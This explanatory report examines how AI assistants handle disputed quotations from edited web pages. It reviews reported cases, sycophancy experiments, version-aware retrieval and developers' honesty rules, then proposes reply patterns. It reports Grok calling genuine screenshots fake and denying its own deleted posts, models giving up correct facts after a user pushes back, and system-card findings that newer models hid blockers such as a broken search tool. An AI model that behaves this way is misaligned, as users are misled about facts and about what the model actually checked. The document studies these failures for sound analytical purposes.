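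The two sides also disagree about who is responsible. Wired advised readers to remember that assistants are probably "stuck in the past". The Tow Center replied that this advice makes users responsible for decisions they can't see. OpenAI says that ChatGPT chooses when to search based on the question, and Perplexity advertises real-time content from the web. The Tow Center considers it a "product defect" when a company sells current answers but its assistant fails to look up a major news event.

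The Tow Center has the better argument about Maduro. "Expected behavior" is a fairer description of the problem in AI Studio, and someone on Google's forum used the same phrase for it, explaining that the consumer site gives its models tools such as search. But a cutoff explains only why a model has no record of an event, not why it tells users that the event never happened or that their evidence is fake. A model whose data ends in September 2024 should treat events in January 2026 as outside its data.

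### Posts that had disappeared

The closest reported cases to the plant dispute involve deleted sources. In July 2025 a user asked Grok whether Elon Musk had had contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok answered as if it were Musk and described a visit to Epstein's home. The reply went viral, and Grok posted an apology. Almost a day later, the original reply disappeared. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that Grok then told users who shared screenshots of the reply that the images were fake. The article's writer had a screen recording of the original.

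In one reply, Grok justified its denial by saying, "I don't respond in first person as Elon". That may be true in general, but it is poor evidence about a particular post that many people had seen. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told the worker that the article must always have said June because newspapers always announce their corrections.

The same month, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts that were later deleted. CNBC's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler* (2025) reports that the next day Grok said it had never made such comments, but also that it could not "confirm or deny" them. If Grok could no longer see the posts, only the second answer was justified.

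A month earlier, Grok had made the opposite mistake. A user asked it to verify a circulating screenshot in which Musk appeared to taunt Stephen Miller, a White House official, about Miller's wife. Grok replied that the post "likely existed and was deleted", according to Mediaite's *‘FFS!’ Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim*. It acknowledged that the image could be fabricated but gave more weight to Musk's habit of deleting controversial posts (Atlanta Black Star, 2025). Musk denied writing the post.

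If Musk's denial is true, Grok accepted a fake screenshot in June and rejected a real one in July. In both cases, it could not find the post. Musk's habit of deleting posts made a deletion plausible, but Grok would also have failed to find a post that never existed.

A web search found no reported case of an assistant denying a page's earlier or later wording after the publisher edited it. This is weak evidence that such denials are rare. Many people had seen Grok's reply about Epstein before it disappeared, so they knew the denial was wrong. But a worker who is told that the article says June may conclude that they misremembered, and not report it.

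### Corrections that did not last

An assistant that admits a mistake to one user can repeat it to the next. In late July 2025, X users asked Grok about a news photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza. Grok said it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014. On 28 July, after other users objected and added context notes, Grok correctly said the photograph had been taken in Gaza City two days earlier. Dirga (2025) reports in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* that it gave the 2014 answer again the following day. The Associated Press, whose photographer took the picture, had it in a dated sequence of photographs of the same scene, so anyone who checked could confirm its origin.

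DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) tracked Grok's replies about a fake video. The earliest screenshot showing a community note, a correction written by X users, is from 2:39 p.m. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but some of its replies still said the footage appeared to be real. A newspaper that adds a correction notice to the plant article could therefore expect the notice to change many of an assistant's answers, but perhaps not all.

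### Why these cases cannot give a rate

A handful of published conversations can show that assistants sometimes reject genuine evidence, and what they say when they do. Readers can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went well.

Reported cases can't show whether false denials are more common than false concessions. A user who holds a genuine article and is told it is fake knows something is wrong and may post a screenshot. False concessions seldom draw such complaints. Suppose assistants make 100 false denials and 1,000 false concessions, and users publicise one in 20 of the denials and one in 1,000 of the concessions. The public record will then contain five denials and one concession, although concessions were ten times as common. The false screenshot of Musk's post came to light because Musk was famous and objected.

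Reported cases also over-represent disputes that are funny or involve well-known people. Grok may appear so often partly because it answers in public. A disagreement about a closing date in a private chat is much less likely to reach a journalist.

Fact-checkers who routinely test assistants avoid some of this bias, but their samples are biased in other ways. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to check. It listed 39 major errors from the first five months. In about half, a model accepted a fake or fictional image or video as real. A model denied something true in only four, and two of those concerned the same footage of a market fire, which Gemini 3.1 Pro called AI-generated before and after Full Fact published its article.

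These numbers don't show that acceptance is the more common failure, because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that turn out to be false, and a model that denied everything would therefore have done well. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the consumer products, and Google said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

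Measuring how often assistants deny genuine quotations requires a known number of them. CJR reports that in early 2025 the Tow Center gave Grok quotations from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked it to identify each article's publisher, date and web address. The researchers knew the source of every quotation, so they could count the failures. But they were testing whether Grok could find an article, and did not give it a copy without the quoted sentence.

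## Experiments on whom models believe and how they read several versions

Controlled experiments avoid the selection bias in published conversations. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same wrong answer to different sources and counted how often models accepted it. Their results give some idea of what an assistant will do when the retrieved copy contradicts what the worker says.

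### One wrong answer from several sources

The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The questions were multiple-choice and came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and asked them again with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they picked the one that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most plausible. Only the source of the claim changed:

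- the user ("I believe the answer is…")
- a friend or other person with no stated expertise
- an expert, such as a professor who teaches the subject
- a textbook or another reference work
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

Models accepted wrong answers from every source tested. They followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user more often than a friend. Results from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive.

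The retrieved copy in the plant dispute also comes from a tool, so a model will probably give it a lot of weight, even as evidence of what the newspaper printed a week earlier.

The test closest to the worker's situation is a variation on the tool test. The user told the model that the tool had returned a particular answer, which was wrong, and the model did not call the tool itself. Most models followed the user's report nearly as often as they followed the tool. The worker's quotation is also a report of what a source contained. If the result carries over, "the article says the plant will close in March 2027" should sway a model much more than "I think the plant closes in March".

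The same readiness would make a model more likely to believe the colleague who quotes the article as giving April, because that claim has the same form. The experiment also left out the hardest part of the dispute, the conflict with the assistant's own copy, which gives June. A model that heard the user's report had no tool result to compare it with.

### When the user and another source disagree

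In a second experiment, each prompt had the user and another source endorse different wrong answers. A typical prompt said that a university professor favoured one option and the user believed another. The researchers swapped the two answers and varied the order of the statements, so neither a claim's content nor its position could explain the result.

When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source over the user, often by a large margin. This works against the worker if the assistant treats the dispute as a person's belief against a document. But the user in these prompts offered only a belief. Nobody has reported what happens when the user quotes a page and the opposing source is a tool's copy of that page.

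Models also had to reply with a single option letter, so they couldn't ask a question, check a source or say that both claims might be accurate. In the plant dispute, the best reply may be that the worker's report and the tool's copy are both accurate, since they can describe different days.

### How far a claim should move a model

Some of the wrong answers in these experiments were sensible given the evidence. Shapira and colleagues use the support available at the time to judge whether a model should have revised its answer, because a credible source can be wrong and an unsupported guess can be right.

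They tested this by telling models that a source was correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The more accurate the source was supposed to be, the more often models adopted its answer. Bayes' rule shows why that is the right direction. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 90 percent and the source's answer 5 percent. Suppose also that the source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options. After hearing the source, the model should give the source's answer these probabilities:

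| Stated accuracy of the source | Probability of the source's answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% |

The model should switch if the source is right more than two-thirds of the time. A model that adopts a wrong answer from a source that is right 90 percent of the time has done nothing wrong, although a test that scores only accuracy would count the answer as an error. Real conversations rarely supply such numbers, and Shapira and colleagues do not claim that models follow Bayes' rule. They found only that models shift more when the source appears more reliable.

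The same standard applies to the assistant. If it tells the worker that it can't confirm the quotation, and a copy containing "March" later turns up in an archive, its reply was still justified by the evidence it had. Replying "The article never said that" would have been unjustified even if the worker had turned out to be wrong.

### Whether models agree in order to please

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human ratings. People give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. If a model agrees to win approval, it should agree less when the user can't see its reply.

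Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount either way.

This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and added a small game. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. The models understood the instructions and used them when the audience mattered to the task.

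The result makes it less likely that a model has the right answer but withholds it from the user. Training could still be the cause, because a model could have learned to agree from people's ratings and kept the habit when no user is watching. In practice, telling an assistant that nobody will be offended probably won't stop it from accepting the colleague's answer of April.

### Less sycophancy, less updating

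A model that rarely gives in to users may also resist them when they are right. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered wrongly and this time suggested the correct answer, so that half of all suggestions were right.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trusted source, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. A sycophancy test alone would make Opus 5 look much better, but it would not show how much less often Opus 5 adopts suggestions from trusted sources.

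Half of the suggestions were right, so these averages limit how well either model can have told good suggestions from bad. Opus 5 accepted at most 54 percent of the valid trusted suggestions, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96 percent of the false ones. In the plant dispute, a model like Opus 5 might reject a genuine archive snapshot, and a model like Sonnet 5 might accept a forged one.

Models could differ simply because some are more confident in their answers and so resist everyone. To account for this, the researchers also compared each model with itself before and after measures meant to reduce sycophancy. One measure was a system prompt instruction that warned only about deferring to the user. For two small open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, they also tried activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs.

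These measures reduced deference to the user, but they also made models less willing to follow trusted sources. The measures that reduced deference most also tended to do most to stop models from accepting good corrections. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the drops were equally large. An intervention could cut deference to users by 40 points and acceptance of trusted sources by 10, and still fit the pattern. The correlation also doesn't show that every possible intervention would reduce both, because the researchers tried only prompts and steering. They expect that separating the two behaviours will take targeted training.

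A developer might respond to complaints that an assistant accepts invented quotations by adding a line telling it not to give way to users. The assistant would then reject April more often. But when the worker returns with a dated snapshot showing March, it might reject that too, even though the new instruction doesn't cover archives.

### The same weights inside the model

The correlation could arise without any shared mechanism. Shapira and colleagues therefore examined whether removing the weights behind sycophancy in the open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, would affect other kinds of updating. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output.

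For each weight *w*, they estimated what would happen to the loss ℓ if they set *w* to zero. The loss is high when the model considers a reply unlikely:

Δ(*w*) = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w* ≈ ℓ(with *w* = 0) − ℓ

A positive Δ means removing the weight should make the reply less likely. The researchers averaged Δ over 512 examples of a model giving in to a user's unsupported claim. They excluded weights that seemed important for ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest averages, about one weight in ten million.

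The altered models gave in to users less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. Their reading, factual recall and coding barely changed. But they became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when the source was correcting a real mistake. None of the examples used to choose the weights mentioned such sources.

The researchers then chose weights again, using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were also in the sycophancy set, whereas two random sets drawn from billions of weights would almost never share one. But repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples reproduced 70 to 85 percent of the set, so the two behaviours share some weights but not all. A remedy might therefore reduce sycophancy without making models less likely to follow reliable sources.

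This part of the evidence comes from two small models, much weaker than current assistants. It supports the behavioural results from the commercial models but can't show that those models work the same way internally.

### Fifteen models under pressure

Shapira and colleagues usually put the false claim in the opening question. In a dispute over a quotation, the worker is more likely to object after the assistant has answered. The researchers also tested this order, using a follow-up that began "Are you sure?" and then gave the wrong answer. The overall patterns held, but adopting the wrong answer to a given question in one format correlated only moderately (0.49) with adopting it in the other, so a model that resists a claim in the opening question may still accept it in a follow-up.

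A larger test of objections appeared in November 2026 in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to questions about climate science, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by supplying fabricated evidence.

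Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that every model gave way on some questions and that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the concessions came at the first sign of disagreement. If the concessions account for the whole fall, simple disagreement alone accounts for about 25 to 28 points of it.

Simple disagreement always came first, so it was tried on every weakly held answer, while expertise and fabricated evidence were tried only on answers that had already survived a challenge. The eight-in-ten figure shows that models changed many answers after an objection containing almost no evidence. Because of the order, it doesn't show that a bare "I don't think that's right" is more persuasive than a false document.

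News coverage can make the result sound more complete than it was. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model gave up on providing correct answers after repeated prompting. But the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style climate questions correctly. If accuracy started near that level and fell by about a third of all answers, more than half of the answers would still be correct.

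The later steps also tested something different from the first, and grouping them together hides this. A model that abandons a fact because the user disapproves has made a simple error, but one that changes its answer after reading a convincing fabricated study may be responding to new evidence as it should. Even so, well-established facts, such as the role of carbon dioxide in climate change, should take more than one study to overturn.

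In the climate test, the user was always wrong, so a model could have earned a perfect score by never changing its answer. Such a model would tell the worker that the article had always said June. The climate facts were also in the models' training data, which is unlikely to show what a newspaper printed last week. Another part of the report tested a skill closer to the one the assistant needs, judging whether evidence supports or contradicts a scientific claim. The best models got only 71 to 77 percent of those answers right, according to Global Issues.

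### Finding the right version

Each question in these experiments has one correct answer, whereas a question about the plant article can have two, depending on the date. Answers about software documentation and legislation can also depend on the date, and *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to answer questions about them.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant passages to a language model. Most such systems compare texts through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Two versions of a page have almost the same meaning, so their embeddings are almost the same, and including a version number in the question makes little difference to which version the system retrieves.

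Stuhlmann and colleagues give an example from PyTorch, a programming library that added a setting called "bias" to one of its components in version 2.1. When someone asks about that setting in version 2.0, ordinary retrieval ranks the 2.0 page last of seven. The pages for 2.1 to 2.5 rank highest because they describe the setting, and the model then reports a default value for a setting that version 2.0 didn't have. An assistant asked about the plant article "as first published" could make the same mistake by answering from the June text, which matches the question just as well.

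A second problem arises when no document mentions the change. Stuhlmann and colleagues call a change between consecutive versions of a document *explicit* if some passage in the collection states it, as release notes do. An *implicit* change can be found only by comparing the two versions. The new closing date would be an explicit change if the newspaper published a correction note, but it is an implicit one if the newspaper edited the article silently. After a silent edit, no search of either version can find a sentence saying that the month changed, because each version gives only one of the dates.

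### How VersionRAG works

VersionRAG prepares a collection in five steps:

1. Record each document's title, type and version.
2. Group the versions of the same document.
3. Put the versions in order and link each one to the next.
4. Split the text into passages and label each with its document and version.
5. Compare consecutive versions with a program, have a language model describe the differences, and store the descriptions. Where release notes exist, take the changes from those.

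When a question arrives, a language model sorts it into one of three types. For the plant article, they might look like this:

- Content: "What closing date did the first version give?" The system searches only passages with that version's label.
- Version listing: "How many versions of the article are there?" It reads off the list.
- Change: "When did the closing month change?" It looks up the stored descriptions of changes.

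The label works as a strict filter. A passage from the wrong version can't enter the results, however well it matches the question.

The researchers built two sets of questions to test the system. VersionQA-Software has 869 questions about 882 document versions, most of them release notes. VersionQA-Legal has 547 questions about 355 versions of five UK Acts of Parliament. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions, and programs checked the answers against the sources. Two people then audited 120 of the answers and found errors in 1.7 percent of them.

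The table gives the percentage of correct answers with gpt-5.4-mini, one of four models the researchers tried. TG-RAG is an earlier system that organises facts by date.

| System | Software documentation | UK legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 40.5 | 24.5 |
| TG-RAG | 52.1 | 32.2 |
| VersionRAG without stored changes | 87.4 | 70.4 |
| VersionRAG | 94.4 | 74.8 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing which version each passage belonged to. A much simpler system that only filtered passages by document and version scored 85.5 percent on software, while VersionRAG without stored changes scored 86.1 percent in the same comparison. An assistant would therefore gain a good deal just from attaching dates to the copies it already has.

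Without the stored changes, accuracy on questions about implicit changes fell from 86 to 59 percent, while accuracy on content questions stayed at 95 percent. About 88 percent of the failures on change questions were confident wrong answers, and the rest were refusals. In one case, the model had passages labeled by version but still guessed the version in which a feature first appeared, answering 3.7 instead of 3.13.

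This failure resembles a false denial, in which an assistant assumes that one copy shows what every earlier copy contained. Better search would not solve it because, as Stuhlmann and colleagues point out, an agent that reads more documents still sees conflicting versions unless it has information about how they relate. They also cite 2025 work by Ouyang and colleagues as confirming that standard retrieval fails on outdated information.

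### Gaps in the history

Web archives miss some versions, so the worker may not find a copy from the first week. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested a similar problem by deleting versions from the software collection and asking 107 of the implicit-change questions again.

The system named the right version 82.2 percent of the time when all versions were present, but 19.6 percent of the time when only 26 percent of them remained, mainly because the right version was often missing. When scored on whether it placed the change in the correct gap between the remaining versions, the system was still 85.0 percent accurate.

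So missing copies made the answers less precise but not less reliable. Likewise, the plant article's captures from 6 and 12 November show that it was edited between those dates, but not on which day.

### From Acts of Parliament to news pages

Legislation is the more news-like of the two collections. Its amendments change a few words in a long text, and it has no release notes. Even so, VersionRAG with gpt-5.4-mini answered about three-quarters of the questions, three times as many as ordinary retrieval.

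The edits were less silent than they seem, though. For nine of ten sampled questions about implicit changes in legislation, the audit found the answer in an annotation in an earlier version. The answers were unstated only in the comparison between consecutive versions. When a newspaper changes a month without a note, there is no such annotation to find.

Stuhlmann and colleagues attribute TG-RAG's poor results largely to its use of dates. Software versions don't follow the calendar; for example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. That explanation doesn't cover legislation, where each version has a date and TG-RAG still trailed VersionRAG by more than 42 points with every model. Dates may still be useful for news articles, whose versions do follow one another in time, but the system also needs to keep each version's text separate.

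VersionRAG needs a version identifier and cannot work out which version was current in, say, the third quarter of 2023. The worker will say "the day it came out" or "last Tuesday", so another component would have to match those phrases to a dated copy. VersionRAG also treats versions as differing only by their place in a sequence. If the newspaper serves different text to phones or to readers abroad, two copies from the same minute can differ even though neither is earlier.

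Computation is less of an obstacle. Adding a version to the software collection used about 5,500 language-model tokens, against at least 135,000 for GraphRAG, a system that re-extracts facts from every passage. Indexing the 4.6 million news versions in the NewsEdits collection at the lower rate would take about 25 billion tokens, although news articles are probably shorter than software manuals. An assistant handling a dispute needs far fewer, since it only has to compare two or three copies of one page.

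The larger difference is that nobody in these tests argues. The questions are neutral, each has a recorded answer, and the collection contains every version at the start. The worker's assistant usually has one version and the worker's claim that there was another. VersionRAG could help it interpret the older copy once somebody finds it. Whether the assistant looks for that copy depends on how much weight it gives the worker's quotation, which the experiments on sources measure.

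## What developers' rules require and what a good reply says

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts it uses in its consumer apps. Both companies set general rules on honesty that an assistant could apply to the plant article, but the assistant has to work out for itself what to do about a page that has changed since the user read it.

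### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

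By that standard, the assistant in the plant dispute can say that its copy gives June, but not that the article never gave March. OpenAI describes the value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That value is a reason for the assistant to tell the worker how old its copy is.

An earlier revision, from August 2026, is more relevant to the dispute. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". When the assistant's copy lacks the sentence the worker quoted, the quotation is an unsupported premise, but nothing has shown it to be false.

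Other parts of the Spec deal with different problems. A new subsection on context covers how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. That could help the assistant see why the worker needs the closing date, but not whether the newspaper printed March. OpenAI also wants its models to remain correctable, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes as making errors visible and not evading monitoring, correction or shutdown. This rule protects people's control over the model, but doesn't oblige the model to accept a user's correction about a newspaper article.

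The chain of command, which ranks whose instructions a model follows, can't settle the dispute either. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) put users below developers and gave tool outputs and quoted text no authority. Neither the retrieved copy nor the worker's quotation therefore has authority as an instruction, and the ranking doesn't cover their weight as evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

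Users and developers can also override some of the rules. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules against lying and sycophancy in the February 2025 Spec applied unless someone explicitly overrode them. The advice to express uncertainty was only a guideline, which context alone can override. An assistant might therefore leave out its doubts when a developer asks for one-line answers, although it could still say "I can't confirm that wording" in one line.

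OpenAI's release notes describe five revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, and none of the listed changes concerns edited pages or old copies. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and a disputed quotation is a difficult case.

A more specific rule would help only if models followed it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, not a claim about how its models behave today. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well models followed the version in force in March 2026. GPT-4o scored 72 percent, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. These scores cover the whole Spec, so compliance with its honesty rules could be higher or lower.

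### Claude and Gemini

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's principles and rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to express beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to judge the material it receives, for example by trusting a well-established tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and by being sceptical of unreliable websites. Neither example quite fits the plant article, because the copy can be from the wrong day even if the newspaper is reliable and the tool is working as designed.

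Anthropic gave Claude two more specific instructions in system prompts from 2025. The first was to think carefully before accepting a user's correction, because users sometimes make mistakes. This covers only the user's mistakes, but an assistant with an old copy of a source should think just as carefully before rejecting a correction. The second was to avoid overconfident claims about the validity of search results "or lack thereof", and to let the user investigate further. This would discourage Claude from treating a missing sentence as proof.

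Anthropic revises these prompts as it releases new models, so a passage from 2025 may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2. The prompts also cover only Anthropic's own apps, and a company that builds an assistant on Claude through the developer interface has to write its own instructions.

Google's warning about stale copies is in its documentation for developers, so a worker using an app built on Gemini won't see it unless the developer passes it on.

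### Building the reply

The assistant can turn these general rules into five steps:

1. **Describe the copy.** Say what it contains and when the tool retrieved it from the site. If the tool gives no retrieval time, say that the age of the copy is unknown.
2. **Say that the quoted words are missing from that copy.** "Your sentence isn't in the copy I have" is a statement the assistant can support. "Your sentence isn't in the article" covers versions it hasn't seen.
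3. **Name the likely explanations.** One or two are enough, and they should fit the evidence, such as a near match or a text that breaks off halfway. The assistant can mention a mistake without accusing anyone, for instance by saying that the wording may come from another report.
4. **Check another copy if possible.** This could be a fresh fetch or a dated snapshot from an archive.
5. **Answer attribution and truth separately.** Say whether the newspaper printed the words, and then say what is known about the closing date.

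Leaving out the possibility of a mistake would be polite, but it would also suggest that the newspaper probably made an edit, even when a mistake is about as likely.

If fetching the source again takes only a few seconds, the assistant should do that first and give the worker the result rather than a list of possibilities. It should also answer the original question about redundancy pay.

### Replies to the worker and the colleague

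Suppose the worker quotes March and the assistant's copy gives June. "The article actually says June 2027" would be a false denial. "You're right, I apologise, the plant closes in March" is also bad, even though the quotation is genuine. The assistant had no evidence for its change of mind, and it has now given the worker an outdated closing date. A better first reply would be:

> The copy I retrieved this morning gives June 2027, and the sentence you quote isn't in it. The newspaper may have changed the month after you read the article, or the wording may come from another report. I'll look for an earlier version.

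If the assistant then finds a snapshot with the worker's sentence, it can be much more definite:

> An archived copy from 6 November contains your sentence, so you quoted the article correctly. The current version gives June. I can't tell whether the company moved the date or the newspaper corrected a mistake, so I'd ask your employer for the closing date before working out your redundancy pay.

When the assistant has the older copy, the worker quotes June and the tool supplies March. The bad reply is "The plant closes in March 2027, not June." A good one admits that the copy may be out of date:

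> My copy of the article is from 3 November and gives March 2027. You may have read a newer version, so I wouldn't rely on my copy for the date. I'll try to fetch the page again.

A second fetch may return the same stored copy. If it does, the assistant should say so, because "I checked again and it still says March" would sound like confirmation. If the assistant doesn't know how old its copy is, it should say that it can't tell whose version is newer.

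The colleague who quotes April should get the same first reply as the worker, with the month changed, since the assistant has the same evidence in both cases. A bad reply would be "Yes, the article originally said April and the newspaper later corrected it", which invents an edit to explain an invented quotation. Once the assistant has searched the archive, the replies should differ:

> Archived copies from 3 and 6 November give March, and the copy from 12 November gives June. I didn't find April in any of them. An archive can miss a version that was online only briefly, but I wouldn't quote the newspaper as saying April unless you have a copy that shows it.

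If the colleague insists, repetition adds no evidence, so the assistant can keep its answer and ask when they read the article and whether they saved a copy. If they send a screenshot, the assistant should compare it with the dated copies. It shouldn't call the screenshot fake just because its copy differs, which is roughly what Gemini 3 did with real articles from 2025. It also shouldn't deny a claim just because it has no record of the event, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro.

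### Disclosing a failed fetch

All of these replies depend on the assistant being open about what it managed to read. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, lists a "Broken Search Tool" test under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". The headings suggest that OpenAI regards hiding such a failure as a form of deception.

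A missing web page can cause the same problem as a missing file. Suppose the newspaper's site returns an error and the assistant has only a search extract that mentions June. If it replies "The article gives June", the worker will assume that it read the article and looked for the quotation. It should say instead:

> I couldn't open the article because the newspaper's site returned an error, so I can't tell whether it contains your sentence. A search result gives the closing date as June 2027.

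Failures during later checks also need disclosure, because each one limits what the assistant can conclude.

| What happened | Misleading reply | Accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returned only part of the page | "Your sentence isn't in the article." | "Your sentence isn't in the part of the article I received." |
| The archive lookup timed out | "There is no archived copy." | "I couldn't reach the archive." |
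| The archive excludes the newspaper's site | "The archive doesn't support your quotation." | "The archive doesn't provide copies from this site." |
| The second fetch returned the same stored copy | "I checked again and the page hasn't changed." | "I received the same copy again, so I still don't know what the page says now." |

The October 2025 Spec already told models to be explicit when they can't fulfil an instruction. Under that rule, if the worker asks the assistant to check the article and the fetch fails, the assistant should say so. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions in the new models. A developer could add a similar instruction about failed fetches. It seems less likely than a warning against deferring to users to make the model reject good evidence, because it wouldn't tell the model to distrust anyone.

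Instructions can still fail, so it would be safer for the application to report the error itself. If it displayed "page could not be opened" next to the link, the worker would see the problem even if the model didn't mention it.

### How the stakes change the reply

If two friends are arguing about a line in a film review, it is probably enough for the assistant to say, "My copy doesn't have that line, but the review may have changed." A wrong answer about a medicine or a contract could do much more harm, so those disputes call for a different reply.

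Suppose a patient quotes a hospital's online leaflet as saying "take 10 mg twice a day", and the assistant's copy gives 5 mg. It matters far less what the leaflet used to say than what the patient should take tonight. OpenAI used incorrect medication doses as an example of a harmful error in the 2025 Spec, and its suggested precautions included expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide. The reply should therefore start with the dose:

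> I recommend checking the label on your medicine or asking a pharmacist before your next dose. The leaflet I retrieved gives 5 mg twice a day, not 10 mg. The hospital may have changed the leaflet, or the two doses may be for different patients.

The assistant shouldn't recommend 5 mg just because it is lower or comes from the newer copy, since too little of a medicine can also be dangerous. It can look for the old leaflet later, perhaps to help the patient report a mistake.

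With a contract, the old wording may be what matters. Suppose a shop owner wants to leave a supplier and quotes its online terms as requiring 30 days' notice, while the current page requires 60. The terms that apply may be the ones in force when the owner signed. A fresh fetch would only confirm the 60 days, so the assistant needs a copy from the right date:

> The terms on the supplier's website now require 60 days' notice, but the version you agreed to may be different. When did you sign, and do you still have the contract or the confirmation email?

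If the assistant finds an old copy, it should quote the clause in full and give the copy's date, because a paraphrase could drop a condition. Until it finds one, it shouldn't draft a cancellation letter that presents the 30-day clause as confirmed.

### Objections to replying this way

These replies can be long, and a worker who asked about redundancy pay may not want a paragraph about web pages. OpenAI has been trying to make ChatGPT's answers shorter. In March 2026 it updated a model to reduce unnecessary caveats, and in May it reported "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". On the day it published the reorganised Spec, it released a more concise and less flattering GPT-6 for free users and those on its cheapest paid plan, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

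But a useful caveat can be short. "My copy from today gives June 2027, but yours may be an earlier version" is only eight words longer than "The article actually says June 2027", and it doesn't imply that the worker is wrong. The March update was also meant to reduce "overly declarative phrasing", which fairly describes the shorter sentence. The assistant can leave further explanation until the worker asks, unless the quotation matters to the answer. If apps displayed the retrieval time beside each link, the reply could be shorter still.

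A more serious objection is that the reply can lend credibility to false quotations. Almost any invented sentence might have appeared in an earlier version, and somebody could post the assistant's "the newspaper may have changed it" as evidence. The assistant can limit this by suggesting an edit only when there is a sign of one, such as a near match or an update notice. If a user attributes an insult to a named manager and nothing in the article resembles it, the assistant should say it found no support for the quotation and decline to present it as the newspaper's words.

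The assistant can also be firm when a source doesn't change. If a user quotes version 1 of a preprint and the assistant has searched the complete text of version 1, "That sentence isn't in version 1" is the right answer. For news pages, some people who invent quotations will still get a less definite denial than they deserve. This seems acceptable because firmer denials would contradict many people who quoted accurately, and because the assistant still hasn't endorsed a quotation it couldn't confirm.

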